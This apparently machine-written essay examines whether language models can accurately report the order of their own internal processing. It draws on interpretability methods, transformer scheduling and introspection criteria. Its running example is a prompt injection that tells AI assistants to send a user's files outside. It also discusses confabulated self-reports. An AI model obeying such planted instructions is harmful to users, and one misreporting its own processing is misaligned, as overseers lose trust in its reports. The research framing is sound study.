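# Can language models accurately report the temporal order of their own processing?

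## How a language model reads and writes, and what it says about noticing

Large language models are neural networks that write text one small piece at a time. Chatbots built on them also make claims about the order of their own processing, such as which problem they noticed first or when they settled on an answer. An order report is a statement in which a model places one event in its own processing before another. Such a report may be false, or it may not refer to anything. Telling these two failures apart takes some knowledge of how the network handles text.

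Suppose a user pastes in a message of 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word) and asks for a summary. At token 100, someone's name is missing a letter. At token 800, a planted instruction tells AI assistants to send the user's files to an outside address, which security researchers call a prompt injection. The model writes the summary, ignores the instruction, and adds, "I noticed the suspicious instruction first and the misspelled name second."

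A human proofreader who wrote that sentence might mean that they noticed the odd line at a glance and the name only on a careful read. The sentence's meaning is much less obvious when it comes from a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six numbered steps, from brainstorming to revision, and said that in the last one it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. Comșa and Shanahan allow that a charitable reader could match some of the steps to real processing, for instance by treating activity in the early layers that represents elephants as "thinking about" elephants. But they find it far more plausible that the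 model was imitating the human self-reports in its training data. An account of one's own processing that sounds sincere but does not rest on access to that processing is usually called confabulation.

The report about the pasted message is harder to dismiss. The message does contain both oddities, and the model could hardly have mentioned them unless something inside the network had registered each one.

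### Tokens, layers and the causal mask

A model first splits its input into tokens, and the splits are not always where a reader would expect. A token's place in the text is called its token position. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". A misspelled name probably takes several tokens too, so "token 100" is shorthand for a short stretch of tokens.

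The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes all the vectors through a stack of processing stages called layers. Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Before the first layer, this vector encodes little beyond the token's identity. After the last layer, the model converts it into a prediction of the next token. The model makes a prediction at every position in the input, not only the last.

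*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026), a viewer for the insides of language models, shows a model's computation as a grid. Token positions run from left to right and layers from bottom to top, and each cell is the computation at one position and one layer. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu study Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model with 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. The pasted message takes up 34,000 cells in this model, and "noticing the misspelling" must happen in some of them.

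Information moves sideways across the grid only through attention. At each position, an attention component computes a query and compares it with a key from each position it can read. It then adds up the values stored at those positions, weighted by how well their keys match the query. (The other main component of a layer, the multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately.) A causal mask limits each position to reading itself and earlier positions, so when a user of MicroLens edits one cell and reruns the model, only cells above it, in the same column or to the right, can change.

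In the running example, the cells at position 800 can use what the network computed at position 100, but nothing at position 100 can depend on the instruction. The network can compare the two oddities only at position 800 or later. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that only the last position has access to the entire input. The next word of the reply comes from that position.

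### Prefill, decoding and written reasoning

A language model answers a prompt in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt, usually all token positions in parallel, and produces the first token of its answer. During decoding, it writes the rest one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

Prefill also fills the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values that attention will need later for every token position and layer. At each decoding step, the model attends to all the stored pairs, and the system then adds the new token's pair, as *Stream2LLM* (2026) describes. Without the cache, the system would have to reprocess the message for every token of the reply.

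So by the time the model writes its first word, every cell belonging to the message already has its value. If "noticing" means detecting the oddities while reading, the model noticed both before it began its reply. But it might register the misspelling properly only during decoding, for example when it copies the name into the summary.

Even with parallel processing, the hardware doesn't always process the whole prompt at once. *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) describes prefill, the stage that processes the prompt, as running either on all prompt tokens together or on one chunk at a time. The same network can therefore run in different orders, so "first" needs a more careful definition than clock time provides.

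The cache also matters because it carries forward results of earlier internal processing, not just the words of the prompt. A text shown to a model in *Latent Introspection* (2026) concludes that nothing in the architecture rules out introspection on prior internal states. That seems right, but although later positions can access the stored results, experiments are needed to determine whether the network uses them to work out what happened when.

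Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this chain of thought in *A global workspace in language models* (2026) as "text they write to themselves while reasoning". It consists of ordinary decoded tokens, which later positions can read like any other text. Suppose the model in the example wrote "there's an odd instruction in here" near the start of its reasoning and "the name looks misspelled" forty tokens later. The model could look up which remark came first, but it may have detected the misspelling before the odd instruction.

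### How researchers look inside

Interpretability researchers study what a network represents and computes as it produces an output. They analyze its activations, which are the vectors in the cells.

A feature is roughly a piece of information that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. In this view, the network represents two concepts together by adding their directions, and represents a concept more intensely with a longer vector. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition of a feature, and that some models represent some things other than as directions.

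A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one piece of information in a model's activations. To build one for misspelled names, researchers would collect many texts with and without them, record the activations, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. A probe can only find what its builders thought to label. It also detects correlation, so, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, it may succeed on activations that have no causal effect on the model's output.

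A lens needs no labels of that sort. It translates the activation in a cell into a ranked list of words. The simplest version, the logit lens, takes the step that normally turns the top layer into a prediction and applies it lower down, as if the model had to answer early. The Jacobian lens corrects for the fact that layers encode things differently. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), it computes

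$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the model's own table for turning vectors into word scores. The matrix $J_\ell$ captures how a small change at layer $\ell$ alters the top layer at the same position and all later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. The result is a list of words that the activation disposes the model to say, now or later. The part of the activations that represents such words is the J-space.

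This lens is relevant to the running example because researchers can use it to look for signs, at a particular position and layer, that a model has detected a planted instruction before it has written anything. When Claude read search results containing a prompt injection, Anthropic found "injection" and "fake" in its J-space, and when it read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out, Anthropic found "ERROR". A misspelled name may well leave a similar trace. But the lens only covers words that are single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, so a detection could happen there without showing up.

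Finding a readable word in a cell also doesn't show that the model uses it. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma for the capital of the state containing a given city. The state's name was readable both at the city's token and at the position where the model gives its answer. Editing the name at the city's token could redirect the answer in 92 to 98 percent of cases, but the model was not using the name at the answer position.

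Finding this out requires an intervention, and the standard one is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. Researchers pick two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". They run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. Then they run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite selected activations with the saved ones, and check whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. For the pasted message, the second prompt would be the same message with the name spelled correctly. If copying the cells at position 100 from the misspelled version into the correct one makes the model's output mention a misspelling, those cells carry enough information to cause that response.

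Copying in the other direction, from the correct version into the misspelled one, tests whether those cells are necessary, and the two tests can give different results. A successful patch at layer 20 also doesn't mean that the detection began there, because a cell at that layer already contains the effects of the layers below it.

In concept injection, researchers add a vector that represents a known concept to a model's activations, then ask the model about its internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, obtained a vector for "all caps" by recording activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracting those recorded on a control prompt. This method is useful for studying self-reports because the experimenter knows which concept was added, and at which layer and positions, without relying on a probe or a lens. Models sometimes report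 the concept correctly. The drawback is that nothing like this happens to a model in ordinary use.

### A fact about order, and a report that depends on it

It is easy to confuse the question of whether there is a fact about which detection came first with the question of whether the model's sentence depends on that fact.

A model's processing could have a definite order without the model being able to report it. Even if researchers proved that the instruction registered at a lower layer than the misspelling, the model's sentence about which it noticed first could still be a guess. The model might have learned from human writing that people mention the security problem before the typo, in which case it would be right about this message only by luck. If there is no fact about the order, the report can't be true, however much access the model has to its own states.

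Lindsey's definition of introspection is the most useful one available for the question of dependence. Under this definition, a model shows introspective awareness if its description of some aspect of its internal state meets four criteria.

The description must be accurate. Suppose a study finds that the detection of the misspelling becomes readable at layer 10 and the detection of the instruction at layer 18. By that measure the model's sentence is false, even if it sounds sensible.

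A report must also be grounded, meaning that it depends causally on the state it describes. Lindsey gives the example of a model that says it is a transformer because it was trained to say so, which is true but ungrounded. To test a report of order, we can reverse the order of the two detections inside the network without changing the text. A grounded report would then reverse too, while a model that habitually lists the alarming item first would write the same sentence as before.

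Lindsey calls the next requirement internality, which means that the state must influence the model's description without going through text the model has already written. The model that looks up the order of remarks in its own chain of thought fails this requirement, even if its answer is correct. Comșa and Shanahan are more lenient. Gemini correctly inferred from the style of its own replies that its temperature, a setting for the randomness of its word choice, was low, and they count this as a minimal case of introspection. The stricter rule seems better for reports of order, since anyone with the transcript could make the same inference.

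The last criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to define. The model must first represent something about its state, rather than translate the state directly into words. Lindsey imagines a model pushed towards the word "love" that begins "I am thinking about" and then produces "love" only because of the push. A report about order could arise similarly. Suppose the instruction leaves a strong trace and the misspelling a weak one. When the model starts a sentence about what it noticed, the stronger trace makes "instruction" the most likely next word, and the model describes whichever item it produced as "first". It would then report an order without representing that one detection preceded the other.

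Lindsey tests for such representations indirectly and does not claim to have shown them directly. The experiments ask questions that the model can't answer from the planted content alone, such as whether it notices an unexpected thought. A similar question here would be whether the model noticed the two problems in the order in which they appear in the message, since an urge to say "instruction" wouldn't lead it to answer yes or no.

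Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, also require that nobody could produce the report from cues in the input alone. Reports of order could easily fail this requirement. The text shows that the name comes at token 100 and the instruction at token 800, and also which of the two is more alarming. A model could build a convincing sequence from either their positions or how alarming they are. The paper also asks for evidence of a separate process that represents the model's states as states. It points out that a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeded a certain length would detect tampering reliably without monitoring anything in that sense.

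Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) adopt Lindsey's criteria in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* and use the design of their test to help meet them. They ask models which of ten token positions received an injected concept, or whether none did. The input text is identical with and without the injection, so it offers no clue to the answer. They score only the first token of the reply, so the model has no text of its own to draw on. They also reject part of Singh and colleagues' complaint, arguing that detecting an anomaly inside the network can count as introspection if the report meets the other conditions. However, their question is about where a change is, and a model can name the right position out of ten without representing anything as earlier or later.

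## What "first" can mean inside a transformer

"First" could refer to more than position in the text. Suppose researchers run the 1,000-token message through Gemma-3-4B, Google's 34-layer model, and use probes to find the onset of each detection, meaning the lowest layer at which a probe finds it. The onset is layer 30 for the misspelled name at token 100 and layer 12 for the planted instruction at token 800. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show how four orders can conflict.

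| Order | What it compares | Misspelled name | Planted instruction | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token position | place in the text | 100 | 800 | the name |
| Layer depth | processing stages passed | 30 | 12 | the instruction |
| Decoding step | how much of the reply exists | nothing yet | nothing yet | neither |
| Clock time | when the hardware computes the cell | varies | varies | either |

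The model's sentence, "I noticed the suspicious instruction first and the misspelled name second", is true of layer depth but false of token position. Both detections happened during prefill, so decoding steps don't separate them, although they would separate two remarks in the reply. Most readers would probably take the sentence to be about clock time, since that is what a human proofreader would mean by it, but that is the order the model is least able to report.

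### Which cells have to wait for which

Some facts about clock time hold on any hardware, because a computer can't compute a cell before it has the cell's inputs. At a single token position, a layer can't begin until the layer below has finished, since it works on that layer's output (*Pipeline-Native Transformers*, 2026). The causal mask also stops a cell from reading later positions. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) points out that a cell can read earlier positions only from lower layers, even if the higher layers at those positions have already finished.

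Together these facts give a simple dependency rule. Write $(t, l)$ for the cell at token position $t$ and layer $l$. Then

$$(t, l) \text{ depends on } (s, k) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad s \le t \ \text{ and } \ k < l.$$

(The keys and values that layer $l$ reads count here as output of layer $l-1$, since the network computes them directly from that output.) The rule covers everything the computation requires, which can include values that don't affect the answer. For example, attention may give an earlier position almost no weight, but the hardware still needs that position's key to compute that weight.

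The cell (50, 30) depends on the cell (10, 12) because it is at a later position and a higher layer. Information could cross from position 10 to position 50 at layer 13 and then move up, or it could move up to layer 29 at position 10 and cross at layer 30. Every schedule therefore has to compute (10, 12) before (50, 30).

Swapping the layers gives the cells (10, 30) and (50, 12). The cell (50, 12) can use results from position 10, but only from layers 1 to 11. The cell (10, 30) can use results from layer 12, but only at positions 1 to 10. Neither depends on the other, so the hardware can compute them in whichever order is convenient. It computes (50, 12) first if it takes the whole prompt through one layer at a time, and (10, 30) first if it takes each token through all the layers before starting on the next.

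This holds for any two cells A and B. If B depends on A, every schedule has to compute A before B. If neither depends on the other, the hardware can compute A and everything A needs while B waits, because B is not among the things A needs. It can equally do the reverse. So A precedes B under every schedule only if B depends on A. (Physics has a similar case in events too far apart for light to travel between them, which observers in relative motion can place in either order.)

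Pairs of cells without a fixed order are very common. Of the 34,000 cells in the pasted message, the cell where the model detects the instruction, (800, 12), depends on 8,800 others, and 4,422 others depend on it. The remaining 20,777 cells, about 61 percent, have no fixed order relative to it.

Nothing at token 100 can depend on anything at token 800. By this rule, if the network detects the misspelling at the name itself, the instruction can't come first under every schedule, whichever layers are involved. Detections at (100, 12) and (800, 30), for example, would have a fixed order, with the misspelling first. The model's sentence could be true in this strong sense only if the network detects the misspelling at a later token. It might do so at token 1,000 in layer 25, after attending back to the name, or while it copies the name into the summary.

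### The schedules that servers use

Commercial servers vary the order of the work. They handle many users at once, and a long prompt can delay everyone else's replies. A common remedy is chunked prefill, which splits the prompt into chunks. *From Tokens to Layers* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a server runs each chunk, typically 256 or 512 tokens, through all the layers before starting the next. With 512-token chunks, the misspelled name is in the first chunk and the instruction is in the second, so the server computes (100, 30) before (800, 12). If it runs the message in one piece, it computes (800, 12) first.

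Whether a server splits a prompt can depend on mundane settings. According to *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026), version 0.4.1 of the serving program SGLang uses 2,048-token chunks on any graphics card with less than 25 GB of memory. Version 0.6.3 of vLLM, another serving program, splits prompts only if its operator has allowed for more than 32,768 tokens of context. On the paper's 24 GB card, with a context limit of 16,384 tokens, SGLang therefore used chunks and vLLM didn't. If 1,500 tokens of other text came before the pasted message, the name would sit at token 1,600 and the instruction at token 2,300, on either side of SGLang's chunk boundary. Which detection came first by the clock would then depend on which program the operator had installed.

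Lee and colleagues propose a schedule that divides the work by layers instead. In layered prefill, the server runs the whole prompt through one group of layers, then the next, while still generating other users' replies. The method suits models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, and it cut the wait for the first token of a reply by up to 70 percent. Under this schedule, the server computes (800, 12) before (100, 30).

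The computations can also run in a diagonal order, which *TeraPipe* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021) uses to speed up training. While one device works on a stretch of text at some layer, another works on the preceding stretch at a higher layer. If every stretch were a single token and every device held a single layer, (10, 30) would run at step 39 and (50, 12) at step 61. Li and colleagues note that the method doesn't change the model's accuracy, because it changes only when each computation happens.

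### Why a report can't reveal the schedule

Every one of these schedules applies the same operations to the same inputs, so every one produces the same activations, apart from rounding. The model's report depends on those activations and on the random numbers that the server draws when it picks words. In symbols,

$$R = f(a(x), u),$$

where $R$ is the report, $a(x)$ is the full set of activations for the text $x$, and $u$ is the random draw. The schedule is not among the inputs. So for a given text, the report can't carry any information about the schedule.

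Suppose a server processes the pasted message twice with the same random draw, once in 512-token chunks and once in a single piece. The model writes the same sentence about the order of (100, 30) and (800, 12) both times. If the sentence is about clock time, it is false of the chunked run and true of the unchunked one. Nothing inside the network differed that could have led the model to write something else, so its report can be right only by luck.

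The same goes for text the model wrote itself. A server that has discarded its key-value cache can rebuild it by running the conversation through the network again, and a reply that took ten seconds to write can go through in one parallel prefill. In an online post about their paper *Latent Introspection*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues remark that cached and recomputed keys and values are identical from the model's point of view. The model therefore can't distinguish an original cache from a rebuilt one by reading it.

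The phrase "apart from rounding" leaves room for a real objection, because rounding can make the output depend on the schedule. Computers round the result of each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that graphics chips group their sums differently depending on how much work they process together, and that the resulting small differences can build up until the model writes a different word.

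Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, ran the same prompts under different chunk sizes and checked whether the model's scores for every possible next token matched to the last bit. With vLLM's default settings, 49 of 90 comparisons matched for Llama-3.1-8B and none of 90 for Gemma-3-4B. They also had the models write a reply token by token, then fed the finished text through prefill. In that test, 53 of 384 comparisons matched for Llama and 5 of 384 for Gemma.

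Outsiders can use such traces to identify the hardware and software a model runs on. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) distinguished between graphics chips with 84 to 100 percent accuracy, with access to the model's internals. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) needed only the text of the answers. When asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, one model had a 38 to 56 percent probability of answering "Yes", depending on which of three setups it ran on. The paper trained a classifier on answers from 30 combinations of serving program, attention software and chip. When the models always output their most likely word, the classifier identified all three components every time, from as few as 113 prompts. Some prompts were made long to trigger chunked prefill.

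So on an ordinary server, a model's output can carry a little information about how the server did the work, but the model may not be able to use it. The classifier compared many answers with recordings from known systems, whereas a model writing one reply has a single set of activations and no record of what they would have been under another schedule. Perhaps developers could train a model to recognize the traces. It would then identify the software from its arithmetic and infer the order of events from that, which is quite different from noticing which detection came first.

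The traces can also be removed. Qin and colleagues built a serving program, Vosti, with machine-checked proofs that chunking, batching and cache reuse leave the scores unchanged. All 5,488 of their comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models matched exactly. On such a system, the argument holds without the qualification about rounding.

A model could report the clock order correctly if a server logged when it computed each chunk and pasted the log into the prompt. But the model would be getting the order from text, as anyone else with the log could. Its report would be about the log, and would be wrong if the log was wrong. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) includes a similar test, in which models judge which of two replies took longer to generate and are sometimes given misleading timestamps.

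Without timestamps, a model has to estimate timing from what it knows about the task. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) asked models how long they would take to complete agentic tasks, and their estimates were five to ten times too long. Estimates made after the task were even less accurate. These are judgments of duration rather than order, but one would expect large errors from systems with no access to a clock.

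### Does parallel processing make every order report empty?

It is tempting to draw a much stronger conclusion:

1. Attention lets a transformer process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel.
2. If a system processes everything in parallel, no part of the processing comes before any other.
3. An order report says that one part came before another.
4. So every order report by a transformer is false or empty.

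The claim about attention is roughly right for prefill, chunking aside, but parallel processing doesn't mean that nothing comes before anything else. A transformer processes the positions within a layer in parallel but runs the layers one after another. The causal mask also prevents information from moving from later positions to earlier ones, so (10, 12) comes before (50, 30) even when the hardware handles all positions side by side.

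Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on the sequential part. They ask how long a chain of elementary operations the network needs if it has unlimited hardware for doing things side by side. For Gemma 3 4B and a text of $T$ tokens, they calculate an upper bound of

$$6036 + 10 \log_2 T,$$

or about 6,136 operations for the pasted message. Doubling the length of the message adds only ten. So the sceptic is right that a transformer reads a longer text mostly by doing more at once, but the chain doesn't shrink to nothing. In a standard transformer, its length is proportional to the number of layers, as *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes.

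The chain of layers is short enough to limit what models can do. Fan and colleagues trained small transformers to track a walker on a grid through 100 moves and turns. A person can do this easily by updating the walker's location after each move, but in a transformer each update has to happen in a higher layer than the last, and the number of layers is fixed. The standard transformer reached 68 percent accuracy. A modified version, in which later positions could read the upper layers of earlier ones, reached 100 percent. A similar limit applies to what models can truthfully report about their reading. Gemma-3-4B can perform at most 34 successive layer computations between the pasted message and the first token of its reply, so an account of a hundred thoughts during prefill, each building on the last, must be false.

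Decoding is an even clearer counterexample to the sceptical argument. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) describes it as a chain in which each pass through the network must wait for the token from the previous pass. This adds a dependency that prefill lacks, since the top layer at one position determines the token that enters the bottom layer at the next. If positions 10 and 50 belong to the reply instead of the prompt, (10, 30) does come before (50, 12).

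The connection is narrow, though. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) calculates that a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, and the token is the only route by which a high layer can influence a lower one. But it is enough to settle the order. If the network detects the instruction during prefill and doesn't register the misspelling until it copies the name into the fortieth token of its summary, then "I noticed the instruction first" is true under every schedule.

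The sceptical argument therefore works only against order reports that make claims about clock time when neither detection depends on the other. Claims about two detections in a prompt will often be of this kind, but researchers have to locate the detections to check any particular claim.

### Other ways of running and building models

Speculative decoding slightly relaxes the requirement that a model finish one token before it starts processing the next. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which it can do because it doesn't have to generate each token before processing the next position. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and discards the rest. Within a batch of guesses, the large model may compute layer 12 at a later position before layer 30 at an earlier one, as in prefill. The batches still run in order, and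 the large model still accepts tokens in order, since it can't accept a guess before it has accepted the preceding ones.

In models that attend in both directions, every position can read every other, so only the layers determine which cells depend on which. The cell (10, 30) here depends on (50, 12), so every schedule must compute (50, 12) first. If such a model detected the instruction at layer 12 and the misspelled name at layer 30, it would have detected the instruction first in the strong sense. Li and colleagues exclude these models from their diagonal schedule and give BERT, an older model that reads text without writing replies, as an example. Diffusion language models also have an order of passes, since they revise a stretch of text over repeated passes, up to 48 in the case that *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) analyses.

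The modified transformer that Fan and colleagues built for the walking task gives the opposite result. Its later positions draw on all the layers of earlier ones, so (50, 12) depends on (10, 30), and the misspelling at token 100 would come first. So the same two detections can have no fixed order in one network and opposite orders in two others.

### Janus on how information flows

*Latent Introspection* gave a model a text saying that introspection on earlier internal states is possible. The text drew on *How information flows through transformers*, a 2025 post on X by the pseudonymous writer Janus. The argument matters wherever there is a fact about the order of processing, because a model could hardly know that fact if its earlier processing were gone by the time it wrote the report.

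Janus counts the paths that information can take through the network. To get from one point to another, it has to move up some number of layers, $n$, through the residual stream, and right by some number of positions, $m$, through the keys and values. It can make these moves in any order, so the number of possible paths is

$$\binom{m+n}{n}.$$

For 18 layers and 40 positions, that comes to about 450 trillion. The post also treats the network as a graph of causes and effects, and notes that there is more than one way to slice the graph into successive moments. The different schedules slice it in different ways.

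The enormous number of paths gives only limited support to the case for introspection, because all the paths into a cell end in the same vector, and Janus acknowledges that the size of this vector is the bottleneck. The paths also exist whatever order the hardware computes the cells in, so the model can't use them to determine which of two independent cells was computed first.

The dependency rule also makes access uneven. Later positions can read the instruction's detection at (800, 12) from layer 13 upwards, which leaves 22 layers for comparing it with other information and putting the result into words. They can read the misspelling's detection at (100, 30) only in layers 31 to 34. Tirosh and colleagues cite evidence from two-step questions that this can matter in practice. A model sometimes computes the intermediate answer in a layer so high that the remaining layers can't complete the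 second step. In a 2024 experiment, Biran and colleagues corrected up to 66 percent of these failures by feeding the late result back into an earlier layer. Detecting a misspelling only at layer 30 might likewise leave too few layers for the model to report much about when the detection happened.

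## When a concept forms across layers, and when it becomes reportable

In the pasted message, imaginary probes first detected the planted instruction at layer 12 and the misspelled name at layer 30. These onsets show which one the model noticed at an earlier layer only if "noticing" means that a probe can decode the concept from the model's activations. Noticing could also mean that the network uses the concept, or that the model could put it into words if asked, and the onset can differ for each meaning.

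Suppose a probe can detect the misspelling from layer 6, because spelling is close to the surface of the text, but can detect the suspicious instruction only from layer 12. The network might not use the misspelling until layer 20, and the model might be unable to report it using representations below layer 24. For the instruction, use might begin at layer 14 and reportability at layer 16. The statement "I noticed the suspicious instruction first" would then be true if "noticed" refers to when the network used the information or when the model could report it, but false if it refers to when a probe could detect it.

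These onsets also differ in real models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to continue passages whose lines broke at a regular width. The model broke its lines at roughly the right column, so it must have been using a count of characters, but the Jacobian lens showed no number anywhere in the prompt. When the researchers used the lens's vectors to swap every count in the forties for one in the sixties, the line breaks did not move.

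They then asked the model how long a line was. It answered "46", and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty token positions. The same swap changed the answer to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the count, the swap changed "F" to "S". So the network can use a count that isn't in reportable form, and can make it reportable when a question requires it. The pattern held across eleven passages.

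### Three lenses and their onsets

Researchers who want to follow many concepts at once use a lens rather than a set of probes. They apply it at every layer and record where a word first ranks near the top of the list. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens all turn a vector $z_\ell$ into word scores as the model does at its top layer, with $\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(z_\ell))$, but they prepare that vector differently:

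$$z_\ell = \begin{cases} h_\ell & \text{logit lens} \\ A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell & \text{tuned lens} \\ J_\ell h_\ell & \text{Jacobian lens} \end{cases}$$

The logit lens leaves the residual stream $h_\ell$ as it is. This is possible because each layer adds to the vector without replacing it, so an early vector has the same dimensions as the last one, as the LessWrong post *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* explains. For the tuned lens, researchers fit a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ so that the scores match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The matrix in the Jacobian lens is instead the average response of the top layer, $L$, to a tiny change at layer $\ell$:

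$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{p,\,s,\,u}\; \frac{\partial\, h^{(p)}_{L}(u)}{\partial\, h^{(p)}_{\ell}(s)}, \qquad u \ge s$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $s$ is the position of the change and $u$ is the position of the response. The network uses a concept in a particular way in each prompt. Averaging over many prompts removes most of these prompt-specific effects and leaves the concept's general tendency to make the model say a word, now or later.

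Including later positions is important. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains why in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up that Jordan played basketball, but "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word, so a lens that considers only the next word can easily miss it.

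Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on a question whose answer is "red" and whose unspoken intermediate step is Mars. They number layers by percentage of depth, so "layer 38" is 38% of the way up.

| Lens | Layers 38 to 58 | Higher layers |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | "color" | "Mars", then "red" |
| Logit | fragments such as "vah" and "valea" | "Mars", then "red" |
| Tuned | "red" | "red" |

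From the tuned lens alone, a researcher would conclude that the model reached its answer by layer 38, before it identified the planet. The logit lens shows the planet and the answer in the right order, but it misses the earlier step in which the network represents that the question is about a color.

The tuned lens skips ahead of the model's processing because researchers fit it to the final prediction, so it uses any correlation between an early activation and the eventual answer. If early activations indicate only that the answer will be a color, the lens gives the most likely color. According to Nanda, the Jacobian instead measures what the model would be more likely to say if it represented a concept very slightly more strongly. Such a small change doesn't set off further processing, so the result reflects what the layer already contains.

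The problem with the tuned lens is worse in roughly the lowest third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues found that in these layers, its advantage over the logit lens in predicting the output came almost entirely from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. An onset there may therefore be unrelated to the input.

The Jacobian lens is the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word, which the paper presents as an advantage. That seems right for questions about onset, because predicting the answer well doesn't show that the network has computed it. The lens also recovered known hidden steps best on all six sets of test prompts, including one built around typos. On multi-step questions, removing its vectors from the activations changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' vectors.

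But the lens can also put an onset in the wrong place. A concept without a single-token name may show up only as a fragment, such as "phot" for photosynthesis, or not at all. The lens also ranked "whale" and "ocean" highly when a model had read only "shark" in a list of animals. If "whale" came up later in the list, the lens would place its onset before the word itself.

Layer sampling also limits resolution. Gurnee and colleagues report results for 25 evenly spaced layers, about four percent of the network's depth apart, so two onsets between the same pair of adjacent sampled layers look simultaneous.

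### Where concepts become reportable

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space carries meaningful content from about layer 38 to layer 92. In these layers, it accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in the activations, beyond what random vectors would explain. About 25 lens vectors are active at once, though many correspond to aspects of the same idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any comma, and one or two at any single layer. Above layer 92, the lens mostly gives the word the model is about to write.

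Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this small part makes a concept reportable, using concept vectors that didn't come from the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activations just before the model answered a "Tell me about" prompt and subtracted the average for a hundred other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space component, built from sixteen lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance.

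Next, they asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they replaced its chosen item with another, such as soccer with rugby, and checked whether the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers. They scaled all the swaps to the same size. The swap worked in 88 percent of trials with pure lens vectors, 59 percent with the J-space components, and 5 percent with the remainders. The remainders' effect also depended on the J-space, since it vanished when the researchers kept the new concept from re-entering the J-space.

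The 88 percent is not very surprising, because the lens selects vectors by their effect on the model's output. The gap between 59 and 5 percent is much better evidence, since both components come from a vector that the researchers obtained without the lens. This gap also shows why the layer where a probe first detects a concept can be a poor guide to what the model can report. A probe may detect "rugby" from any part of the activation, including the 93 percent that contributes almost nothing to naming it.

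The boundary at layer 38 may be an artifact of the lens, which might fail to read lower layers. The paper leaves this open, but it includes one test that doesn't rely on the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", the researchers filled the gap with a weighted mixture of the input vectors for two countries. They varied the weights for sixteen pairs of countries in forty sentences and measured how close the resulting activation was to the one each country's vector produced alone.

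In the lower layers, the activation followed the mixture smoothly. From around layer 38, it was close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at some threshold. This doesn't prove that the lower layers contain nothing the model could report. When a concept strengthens gradually, its onset depends on the cutoff the researcher picks, but that choice matters less when the activation switches abruptly.

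If Gemma-3-4B divided its 34 layers in the same proportions, its J-space would run from about layer 13 to layer 31. An instruction that a probe found at layer 12 could then become reportable almost immediately, while a representation of a misspelling that formed at layer 30 would appear just before the J-space ended.

A concept that forms near the top of the band might also be hard to report from later in the text. Certain attention heads specialize in carrying J-space content from one token position to later ones, and in Claude they are concentrated in the first half of the band. When Gurnee and colleagues disabled the 1 percent of heads that were most specialized for this, the rate at which the model reported an injected concept fell from 54 to 9 percent. A head can only read what lower layers computed at earlier positions, so most of these heads would be unable to carry a concept that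 forms near the top.

### Concepts that enter only when a question calls for them

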